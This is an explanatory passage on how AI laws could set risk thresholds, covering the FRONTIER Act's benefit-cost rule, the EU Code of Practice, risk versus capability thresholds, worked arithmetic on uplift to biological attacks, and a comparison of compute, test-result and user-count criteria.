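An exemption based on these figures would also need a probability. Almost any capable model has some chance of contributing to 50 deaths, so a legislature would have to decide what annual chance is too high, such as one in 1,000 or one in a million. The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act refers only to a "foreseeable and material risk". *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) finds that no major framework for regulating AI has defined acceptable risk in measurable terms or explained how to check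 that a system meets the definition. The EU's Code of Practice expects developers of systemic-risk models to set measurable risk tiers and a level of unacceptable risk, but *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) considers the Code's guidance on how to do this insufficient.

The FRONTIER Act requires the largest developers' safety measures to be good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Suppose two models each have a one in 1,000 chance a year of causing $100 billion of damage, an expected cost of $100 million a year. If one brings $5 billion in benefits a year and the other brings $50 million, only the first passes. This rule is stricter for models that benefit few people, which is the opposite of a de minimis exemption. The result also depends on who estimates the benefits.

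Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung compared risk thresholds with capability thresholds in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). A risk threshold directly limits how much risk is acceptable. For example, a model might not be allowed to add more than a certain number of percentage points to the chance that criminals cause a certain amount of damage. They think this is more principled than a capability threshold but harder to apply reliably. For now, they recommend that developers use risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, and then base most decisions on the capability thresholds. They think regulators should ultimately decide how much risk is acceptable.

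Suppose a regulator will accept at most 0.02 extra successful attacks a year, or one every 50 years, and believes that 20 groups a year attempt one. Then a model may raise each group's chance of success by

0.02/20 = 0.001,

or 0.1 percentage points. The regulator would next look for a test result that corresponds to this much help, such as the number of laboratory steps that novices can complete with the model. But if 200 groups were trying, the limit would be 0.01 percentage points, and a model that looked safe enough before would be ten times over it. Nobody knows the true number of groups.

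Estimating the help is no easier. The ESM3 paper divides a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the pathogen, and judges that ESM3 could make four of them easier. If an attacker had a 50% chance at each step and the steps were independent, the chance of completing all seven would be

0.5^7 ≈ 0.8%.

Raising four of the steps to 60% would double this to about 1.6%, and raising them to 75% would bring it to about 4%. Modest disagreements about each step therefore produce a large disagreement about the total. The paper admits that its ratings are subjective and untested by experiment. It also cites researchers who think today's biological tools are unlikely to make a real attack much easier.

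For aggregate harm, a regulator can use records instead of forecasts. It could exempt a developer until investigators had linked its models to, say, $2.5 million of fraud in a year. Bommasani and colleagues want incident reporting to be mandatory for developers and voluntary for users, and note that such systems can reveal unpredicted harms. But they also cite evidence that people often fail to report even when the law requires it, as with bad reactions to vaccines. Using the reports to decide who is exempt would worsen underreporting, because developers that reported honestly would take on more duties. Reports from victims and banks would be safer to rely on. For catastrophic harm, a threshold based on past damage would cover a developer only after the disaster.

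### California's comparison of the measures

Bommasani and colleagues compare possible thresholds by when the figure is available, how easily someone can measure it, and whether outsiders can check it.

| | Training compute | Test results | Number of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it is available | Before training, as an estimate | After training | After release |
| Ease of measurement | Fairly settled methods | Disagreement over which tests to trust | Often unknown to the developer, especially for open-weight models |
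| Outside checks | Possible for whoever runs or monitors the computers | Possible by repeating the tests | Possible only with data from those who run the model |

They find test results and real-world impact promising criteria because these come closest to what safety laws are meant to control, but think both still have practical problems. They suggest that government testing institutes and the industry's own safety frameworks could help settle which tests to trust. They advise against using compute alone, and say that if legislators use it, it may work best as an easy first filter. More than 60 people and organisations commented on their draft. Those who discussed compute thresholds disagreed about whether to keep them, but all acknowledged that they have significant flaws.

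Bommasani and colleagues don't believe one measure can serve every purpose, and they cite the AI Act as a law that combines several.

They also want legislators to make it possible to replace a measure, not just change its value. The Commission can partly do this, since it can update the criteria in Annex XIII without a new law. Under the FRONTIER Act, only Congress could add a test of capabilities or a count of users.
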